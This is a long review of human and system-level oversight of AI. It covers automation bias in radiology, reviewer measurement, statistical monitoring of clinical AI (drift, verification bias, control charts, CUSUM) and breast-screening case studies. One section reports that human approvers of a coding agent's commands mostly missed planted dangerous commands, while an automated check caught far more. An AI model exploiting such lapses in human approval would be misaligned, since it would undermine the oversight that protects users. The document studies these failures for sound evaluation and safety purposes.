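Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, though how much varies. When radiologists in Milan saw a wrong grade first, the least experienced followed it in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%, but each group had only two people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage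 is based on only 30 readings.

AI advice can change reviewers' confidence without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* records why radiology residents revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their grade, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. They became more confident in their answer but had not necessarily looked at the image again.

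In other studies, AI helped readers. Hall (2025) describes one in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, they got better at ranking cancers above healthy scans, by about 4% on a standard measure, and took no longer. In a commentary, Pesapane cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists' rate of detecting cancer, and attributes the contrast with Taib's results to differences between the readers using the AI. A simpler explanation is that Taib and colleagues reported separately on the scans that the AI got wrong. AI advice can raise a reader's average accuracy and still lower it on those scans.

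### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence on the average effect of combining people with AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

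The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three accuracy figures from each of two tasks in an earlier study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
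|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Researchers have suggested that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers are least useful where the AI is most accurate, which is where an organisation is most likely to install it. Bainbridge described much the same problem in 1983.

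The type of task also mattered. Combinations of a person and an AI lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options, as a reviewer usually does (*g* = −0.27). They did better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though this could be chance. In nearly all the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the last word. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance.

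These averages do not show whether a reviewer is worth employing, because the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier and average accuracy counts every error equally. A reviewer who introduces several harmless errors but prevents a fatal one would lower the average and still be worth employing.

Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Participants typically worked through 30 cases in one session without practice, and never learned which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those conditions (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

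Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Combinations did clearly worse than the stronger party when people got explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31), but tended to do better when they got both (*g* = 0.30), perhaps because people could learn when to trust an explanation. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain this result. Feedback also works poorly when it is late or unreliable. This is a serious problem in screening, where a missed cancer may not come to light for years.

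### Green's argument about false reassurance

The legal requirement for a human reviewer assumes that the reviewer can do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm decides a case, which this report calls active oversight.

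Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably catch an AI's errors. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When people do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse, sometimes in discriminatory ways. A rule that requires human review therefore makes a bad system look safe when it is not, and agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

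Green cites a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court defended the sentence under review by saying the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and that judges' discretion doesn't make the score more accurate.

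Reviewers also get blamed for the AI's errors. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green thinks the people who chose the system are more responsible. This objection would hold even if reviewers were good at catching errors.

Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. Green thinks that before using one, an agency should have to justify it, give evidence that its reviewers can do what the agency expects of them, and get public approval. If an algorithm is acceptable only when reviewers override it often, Green wants the agency to improve it or stop using it.

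The main reply is that oversight can improve. Green calls this an open empirical question and points to child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also suggested that asking people to make their own judgment first was promising, but Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit. Berger and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested people under conditions that prevent learning, though they were replying to Vaccaro's results, not to Green. If they are right, Green's case rests partly on experiments that underestimate reviewers' ability.

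One can also accept Green's evidence and still want reviewers. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants corrected more than half of the system's errors, although most never noticed that it had become less reliable. This is poor protection, but without reviewers every error would have gone through. Reviewers give false reassurance when an agency assumes they catch nearly everything. An agency that had measured its reviewers catching 58% of errors would know how much risk remained.

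### Measuring the reviewers

The *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. But the rate depends on the AI as well as on the reviewer. In the symbols used earlier, it equals *pk* + (1 − *p*)*s*, the AI errors she corrects plus the correct outputs she spoils. A low rate may mean that the AI makes few errors (low *p*) or that the reviewer misses them because she is not paying attention (low *k*).

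Checking whether her overrides were right does not solve this. Here are two invented hospitals, each with 1,000 AI outputs:

| | Excellent AI, careful reviewer | Poor AI, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI errors | 10 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 9 | 9 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 90% |
| Share of AI errors caught | 90% | 9% |
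| Wrong decisions that take effect | 2 | 92 |

The two hospitals have the same override rate and the same share of correct overrides, but one lets through 46 times as many wrong decisions. The difference is in the outputs the reviewer accepted. If a second clinician rechecked 100 of these at each hospital without knowing the earlier answers, she would expect to find about nine errors at the hospital with the poor AI and probably none at the other.

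A hospital can also estimate *k* directly by planting errors. It adds cases with a known answer and a wrong AI output, then counts how many the reviewer catches. The estimate applies only to the kind of error planted, since a reviewer who spots a scan from the wrong patient may still miss a faint tumour. The samples are also small. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, the estimate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Reviewers who expect a test may also concentrate harder than usual. The hospital must keep planted errors out of real patients' records. The test also needs to include correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%.

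Even missing a planted error does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a resident as biased if her answer matches the AI's deliberately wrong one. Taib's readers missed 29% of the difficult cancers before they saw any AI output. Only a comparison with unaided reading can separate such misses from those the AI caused.

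*Time per case* is easy to record and useful at the extremes, since nobody can properly check a 40-page file in five seconds. Within the normal range it is a poor measure of review quality, because skill and carelessness can both make a reviewer quick, and a slow reviewer may be distracted rather than thorough. In Taib's experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds on scans with no AI marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more, so reading time partly reflects how many marks the AI adds.

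Pesapane advises radiologists to write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, so that after a year they can see where the AI fails in their department. These notes would help the hospital check overrides, but it would still have to sample the cases in which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

### Approving the actions of coding agents

Software developers now review AI outputs in enormous numbers. A coding agent writes and runs programs by itself, but may ask permission before it changes a file or executes a command. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. The 97% approval rate is equivalent to a 3% override rate and is just as ambiguous, because most commands are probably harmless, but users may also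 be approving them without reading.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This fits the finding, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

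An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, the testers were not risking their own code, and the comparison leaves out harmless commands that the check would have blocked by mistake. Even so, the gap is very large, and having a person approve each step gave little protection in this setting. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

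In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

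The figures fit that reading, but they do not show that users interrupt at the right moments. Anthropic reported that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also cannot stop actions that have already taken effect. Finding those actions requires a record of what the agent did, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

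## How system-level monitoring works

A monitoring team needs a record of what its system did. The team then finds out what was true of each case, calculates error rates over a period and compares them with a limit. If a rate exceeds the limit, the team investigates and changes the system. The hardest step is finding out what was true, because some errors are discovered within weeks, some only after years and some never.

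### What to log

For every case, a hospital should record the input, the system's output, any override, the time of each and the software version. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes that hospitals review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications, adds the user's role and the context in which the output appeared on screen. The log should include the system's score as well as its yes-or-no output, so that the team can later work out what a different threshold would have done. Without times, a sepsis alert that arrived after the doctor had ordered antibiotics would look like a success in the log, even though it came too late to help.

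The version of the scanner's software can matter as much as the version of the AI. In north-east Scotland, a software upgrade on mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI system would have recalled for tests. The monthly rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. Four machines received the upgrade on different dates, and the rate on each machine jumped when it was upgraded. Nobody had changed the AI, so staff could not have explained the increase from a log that recorded only the AI's version.

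### What a hospital can know, and when

| Figure | What the team needs to know | When it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | The system's outputs | The same day |
| Override rate | The reviewers' decisions | When the review is finished |
| Positive predictive value and false-positive rate | Results of follow-up tests on flagged people | Within weeks |
| Sensitivity | Which of the cleared people had the disease | After months or years |

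The false-positive rate also depends on how many of the cleared people are healthy, which nobody knows yet. This hardly matters when a disease is rare. In the screening example, the system clears 98,029 people, of whom 120 have the disease. If the team counts all 98,029 as healthy, it gets a false-positive rate of 1.498% instead of 1.5%.

This shortcut doesn't work for sensitivity, because those 120 people are a fifth of everyone with the disease. The team has to wait for their cancers to appear. A mammography study described by Imaging Technology News (2025) counted a negative result as correct if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due. Longer follow-up finds more of these, so a programme that waits three years will report a lower sensitivity than one that waits a year, even if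 their systems are equally good. Some interval cancers were invisible on the earlier scan, so no reader could have found them. By the time the team can calculate sensitivity, the hospital may have replaced that version of the system.

### Verification bias

*Verification bias* arises when only some patients receive the reference standard, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains. In cancer screening, for example, only flagged patients have biopsies. Suppose a system flags 480 of 600 cancers, a true sensitivity of 80%. A hospital that counted only the cancers confirmed by biopsy would find those 480 and report a sensitivity of 100%. If it later learned of 60 of the 120 missed cancers, it would report 89%.

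The usual remedy is to have a person review a random sample of the cases the AI cleared. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for systems that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, since hospitals then lose the ordinary audits that compare one radiologist's reading with another's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says that when an AI "judge" checks another system's outputs, clinicians should sample the outputs it accepts as well as those it rejects.

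The sample has to be large. If a radiologist reads 2,000 cleared scans from the screening example, she can expect only two or three to come from women with cancer. If she finds two, that would suggest 98 missed cancers across all the cleared scans and a sensitivity of 83%, but with so few cases the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 98%. She will also overlook some cancers herself, which makes the system look better than it is.

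A hospital can learn more from the same number of readings if it concentrates on scans that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. It must then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. If it reads one in ten of the borderline scans and one in 200 of the rest, each missed cancer it finds among the borderline scans counts as ten, and each one it finds elsewhere counts as 200. It cannot skip the low-scoring scans, because the system may have given some cancers very low scores.

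### Early signals that need no outcomes

While a team waits for outcomes, it can watch for *drift*, a change over time in the patients, the equipment or the AI system that alters the system's error rates. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes methods that track features of the images, the technical data stored with each scan and the spread of the AI's scores. A change in any of these may be an early sign of drift.

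Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, simulated a hospital that sends 100 chest X-rays a day to an AI system. When the share of images that were not chest X-rays rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, their method detected the change within two days. Simple statistics such as average brightness could not separate chest X-rays from other images, so they trained a neural network to extract more useful features. Misdirected knee X-rays are an easy case, though. A slight change in the mix of patients would be harder to detect and might matter more.

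These signals can also raise an alarm when the system has not got worse. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, a sepsis model made by the records company Epic began to alert far more often. EHRIntelligence reports that the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, which researchers quoted by Healthcare IT News thought could explain the higher share. Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses still had to answer them all.

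A steady flag rate can be more dangerous, because people may wrongly take it as a sign that the system is working well. Suppose the sensitivity of the system in the screening example falls from 80% to 70%. In 100,000 screens, it would miss 60 more people with cancer, but its flags would fall only from 1,971 to 1,911. Chance alone moves that total by about 44 in a typical year, so the drop would probably go unnoticed.

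Another approach is to compare the system with other models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) tests a group of models that run alongside a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain and estimate how much confidence each of its results deserves. The hospital needs neither the correct answers nor access to the detector's internal workings. A doctor who uses these estimates to decide which scans to recheck is exercising active oversight. A hospital could also track the estimates over months to look for drift, which the paper suggests but does not test. The weakness is that the models may share a flaw and agree on the wrong answer.

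### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Some systems predict an event that doctors then try to prevent. If they succeed, the prediction looks wrong.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its AI flags 100 of them as likely to develop sepsis. Without the AI, 60 of the 100 would develop it, as would 20 of the other 900. The AI's actual positive predictive value is 60% and its actual sensitivity is 75% (60 of 80). The doctors treat the flagged patients early, and half of the 60 stay well. The records then show 30 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so the positive predictive value appears to be 30% and the sensitivity 60% (30 of 50). If the treatment had worked for all 60, both measures would have appeared to be 0%.

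Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations where the AI's real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might retrain or abandon a system that was saving lives. The share of patients without alerts who stay well is unaffected, as long as the AI influences doctors only through its alerts.

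The cleanest way to measure the AI's accuracy is to hide its output for some randomly chosen patients. But once doctors rely on the alerts, hiding them could harm those patients. A hospital could instead track whether fewer patients develop sepsis, but that number also depends on the season, the treatment and whether doctors trust the alerts.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the AI-prompted treatment prevented, and add them back:

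true positive predictive value = observed value + (share of all patients whom the extra treatment saved ÷ share of all patients flagged)

In the example, this is 0.30 + (0.03 ÷ 0.10), or 60%. The 0.03 is hard to estimate because nobody can observe which patients would have fallen ill without treatment. Doctors treat the patients they think are sickest, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would be misleading. The hospital has to adjust for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and it can never prove that it has done so.

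*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) also adjusts for doctors' choices, by weighting patients according to how likely doctors were to treat them. This requires a preliminary phase in which the hospital uses the AI without this monitoring and only learns which patients its doctors treat.

The problem is much smaller in cancer screening, because the biopsy comes before treatment. Removing the tumour afterwards does not change the pathologist's finding that it was there.

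### Control charts

Even if a system never changes, its measured error rate will vary from month to month. A *control chart* plots the rate over time and marks the range that chance would normally produce. A team investigates when a point falls outside that range.

Suppose the screening programme tests 100,000 people a year, or about 8,283 healthy people a month, and its normal false-positive rate is 1.5%. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is the square root of 0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 8,283, or about 0.13 percentage points. Control charts commonly set their limits three standard deviations either side of the normal rate, here at 1.1% and 1.9%. If the true rate rises to 2.0%, each monthly rate has about a three in four chance of crossing the upper limit, and the chart takes about six weeks on average to detect the change.

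This type of chart is easy to read but slow to reveal a problem, partly because the team sees the result only at the end of each period, as Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. The team also plots each month separately, so five months at 1.8% would each stay within the limit, even though together they would be strong evidence of a problem.

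### Cumulative-sum charts

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from one person to the next. The team chooses an acceptable rate and a bad rate that it wants to detect, here 1.5% and 2.0%. For the programme, the difference would mean about 500 more false alarms a year. After each healthy person's result, the team updates a running sum *S*:

***S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)**

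The score *W* is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the bad rate than at the acceptable one:

- for a false positive, *W* = ln(0.020 ÷ 0.015), or about +0.288
- for a correct negative, *W* = ln(0.980 ÷ 0.985), or about −0.005

At a rate of 1.5%, there are about 66 correct negatives for each false positive. Together they subtract about 0.33 from the sum, more than the false positive adds, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 2.0%, there are only 49, which subtract 0.25, so the sum has a net gain of about 0.04 for each false positive and rises until it reaches a set threshold and triggers the alarm.

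The sum never falls below zero. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons' results, explains that this lets the chart detect deterioration quickly even after a run of good results. Without this rule, an excellent year would produce a large negative sum, which later bad results would have to cancel out before the alarm could sound.

The team also has to choose the alarm height. A low alarm sounds early but often sounds for nothing. These are approximate averages for the programme, assuming that the sum is at zero when the rate rises:

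| Alarm height | Time between false alarms at 1.5% | Delay after the rate rises to 2.0% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 weeks | 6 days |
| 3.5 | 5½ months | 13 days |
| 5 | 2¼ years | 20 days |
| 9 | 130 years | 39 days |

The delays do not include the weeks it takes to get follow-up results. *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring hospitals' surgical results, cites a height of 3.5 from earlier work but sets its own limits so that the chance of a false alarm over six years is 5%. The screening programme would need a height of about 9 to match that false-alarm rate. A height of 5 looks better here, since detecting a real problem almost three weeks earlier is well worth one unnecessary investigation every two years.

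*KAISEN* (2026) shows the same trade-off in tests on patient data. It introduced an artificial change into 48 runs covering 16 diseases and tried three alarm thresholds. Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, but the chart detected the change in 38 runs instead of 41, and the median delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods.

A fair comparison of two charts sets them to the same long-term rate of false alarms and counts how many patients pass before each detects a change, as Neuburger, Walker and colleagues did in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (2017). The monthly control chart described above would give a false alarm for a high rate about once in 50 years. A cumulative-sum chart set to match it would detect a rise to 2.0% in about five weeks instead of six. It would detect a rise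 to 1.75% in about three and a half months instead of nearly seven, if the team had designed it for a change of that size. The version designed for 2.0% would be of little use for detecting this smaller rise, because its sum tends to climb only when the rate is above about 1.74%.

### Investigating an alarm

An alarm shows that a rate has changed, but not why. The team should first check that the change is real. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging systems that it built in-house, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. One chart showed a sudden jump in the number of radiologists' responses to a system's results. The cause was a single new user who had been clicking on the wrong system's results.

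If the change is real, rerunning a fixed set of old cases with known answers can help find the cause. If the system's answers differ from its earlier ones, the software has changed. If they are the same, the cause is probably the new patients, the scanners or the way staff use the system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that fixed cases cannot show whether a system is still reliable on current patients, so clinicians need to review new cases as well.

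Some causes become visible only when a team reviews many failures together. At Mayo, a system that outlines the arteries of the head and neck kept crashing, and each report seemed to describe a different problem. The annual review found that most of the failures involved scans from a new type of CT scanner. These scanners often produced very large images or very thin slices, and the review found that the system could not handle either.

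### Acting on the result

The mildest response is to change a threshold. In the Scottish example, using separate thresholds for the old and new scanner software cut the share of women the AI would have recalled from 48% to 13%, which was still more than twice the share a human reader recalled. The share of screen-detected cancers that the AI flagged also fell, from 98% to 91%. Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, because it doesn't make the system better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

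A stronger response is to restore human review, either for every case or only for those where the system is failing. Mayo stopped sending the large and thin-slice images to its artery system and left them to specialists. The specialists took a median of 44 minutes without the AI's outline and 19 minutes with it. But the system had often spent over an hour on such an image before it crashed, so the change saved time. A hospital can do this only if it still has people with the time and skill to handle the cases.

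*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining the system only after an investigation has found the cause of the problem, since a new model won't fix a badly adjusted scanner. The hospital should then test the new version as if it were a new product. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes *silent deployment*, in which a system runs on current patients but nobody sees its outputs. The team can measure its accuracy cleanly because the AI cannot yet affect anyone's treatment.

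The most severe response is to suspend or retire the system. When a technical change cut off the images going to a system that outlines the prostate, Mayo retired it because another model was already available.

A team does not have to try these responses in order of severity. It can suspend a system in minutes, while retraining may take months, so if patients are in danger it should suspend first and investigate afterwards. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises departments to set both a warning threshold and a stop threshold in advance, and to keep a plan for returning to the previous version. Otherwise people will have to decide how poor performance must be to justify stopping the system while under pressure to keep it running.

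### What hospitals do in practice

The best figures on hospital practice come from a survey of American hospitals. According to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024. Those hospitals reported the following checks:

| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
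|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

About four in ten of these hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models, and 18% did not know whether they monitored any. Monitoring may be weaker than these figures suggest, because about half of the hospitals invited did not respond, and a hospital could answer yes even if it had looked at the figures only once. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe existing monitoring as often manual and sporadic. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after release.

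Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals use it mostly to write notes on patients' visits. The monitoring figures for 2024 cover only predictive AI, and error rates are harder to define for a written note than for a yes-or-no answer.

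Radiology has gone further than most fields in monitoring its AI systems. In 2026, the American College of Radiology approved guidance that tells imaging departments to keep an inventory of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally, monitor it for drift and set rules for when to stop using it. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from each written report, and the registry compares that finding with the AI's output. Hospitals can see how often the two agree and compare their results with national benchmarks.

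Measuring how often radiologists agree with the AI gives registries quick results without waiting for biopsies, but agreement is a weak reference standard when the radiologist has seen the AI's answer. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers who used AI found only 39% of the cancers the AI had missed. A registry would have counted the other 61% as agreement. Disagreements also need checking, because the human may be the one who is wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted data on hospital quality, in which human staff were wrong in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI.

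The history of Epic's sepsis model shows that hospitals notice excessive alerts by themselves more easily than missed cases. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The missed cases were a more serious weakness, which researchers there found by comparing the model's alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). The model had missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of patients, which means that roughly one alert in eight was correct.

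The researchers defined sepsis by official diagnostic criteria, while Epic's definition relied on the treatment patients had received, so their results are not directly comparable with Epic's own. To find the cases the model missed, the researchers had to check the records of patients who had never triggered an alert. Neither the nurses' complaints nor a count of alerts could have revealed those cases.

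## How much human review remains in breast, eye and skin screening

When a screening AI classes a patient's images as normal, it raises no alert. Some programmes still have two people look at each of these images. Others are moving towards *autonomous use*, in which some AI outputs take effect without a person checking the case.

| Programme | Who looks at an image that the AI classes as normal | Stage reached |
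|---|---|---|
| Breast, Germany | Two radiologists | Everyday use, studied at 12 sites |
| Breast, Sweden | Usually one radiologist | Completed randomised trial |
| Breast, England | One reader, plus arbiters if she wants to recall the woman | Tests that did not affect patients' care |
| Eye, England | Nobody, except for a random 10% of cases | Proposal |
| Skin, England | Nobody once a site has moved to autonomous use, unless the patient has black or brown skin | Conditional use in the NHS |

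When people review fewer screening images, a programme depends more on monitoring to find what the AI missed. Monitoring can find these misses within weeks in eye screening, but it takes years in breast screening.

### Germany: two radiologists and a safety net

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist, and the programme recalls the woman for tests if the suspicion remains. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites that had added an AI system made by the Berlin company Vara. Vara staff co-wrote the study, which is known as PRAIM.

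The system tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. A radiologist first read each of these 1.5% without help. If she saw nothing wrong, the software alerted her, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the system, the software issued this alert for 2,233 women. The radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers.

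Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3). The comparison was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used it for mammograms tagged "normal" and switched to their usual program for the rest, so the group without AI contained more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the correction. The correction is reasonable because the bias worked against the AI and other methods of analysis gave similar results.

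The radiologists could still catch cancers the AI missed, and they found 20 among the 154,891 mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the system would have tagged the same way, or about one in 4,300. At that rate, the radiologists in the AI group would have found 36. Perhaps the tag made them less careful. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged mammogram and 30 seconds for one with neither a tag nor an alert. But chance alone would produce a difference in detection rates this large about one time in twenty, and the radiologists' choice of cases may also have contributed. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found far more.

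Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. Compared with screening without AI, the programme would have needed 57% fewer readings, recalled 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers. The increase in cancers found was 17.6% when people read everything. The calculation omits any cancer that the AI tagged as normal and both radiologists missed, which weakens the case for autonomous use. Those cancers will emerge over two to three years, and the study required only 200 days of follow-up. Some of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may also have been correct, and it will take just as long to find out.

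Monitoring must also look for harm from cancers the programme did find. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts that sometimes never becomes dangerous. A woman whose DCIS would have stayed harmless gains nothing from treatment. No reviewer can identify her, because the biopsy correctly shows DCIS. Only comparing large groups over many years can show whether finding more DCIS leads to fewer dangerous cancers later.

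### Sweden: usually one radiologist

The Swedish MASAI trial removed the second radiologist from most cases in its AI-supported group. An AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

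About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% were read twice, the average would be 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
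| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial mainly tested whether removing readers increased interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. Its researchers decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening stayed within that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by crediting AI with a 12% reduction. The difference was about 82 interval cancers against 93, which chance could easily explain. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

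The rise in sensitivity may also reflect some overdiagnosis. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would have appeared at a later screen or never. Sensitivity counts all of them as successes, although finding a cancer one round early can help a woman a great deal and finding one that would never have troubled her does harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That makes overdiagnosis less likely than if most had been DCIS, but the next screening rounds will provide better evidence.

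A radiologist still reads every image and can catch a cancer to which the AI gave a low score. For nine women in ten, however, no second radiologist can catch what the first one misses. The remaining radiologist also sees the AI's marks, and in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers with AI found far fewer of the cancers that it had left unmarked. MASAI compared two whole screening arrangements, so it cannot show how many AI errors the single radiologist corrected or what would happen without that radiologist.

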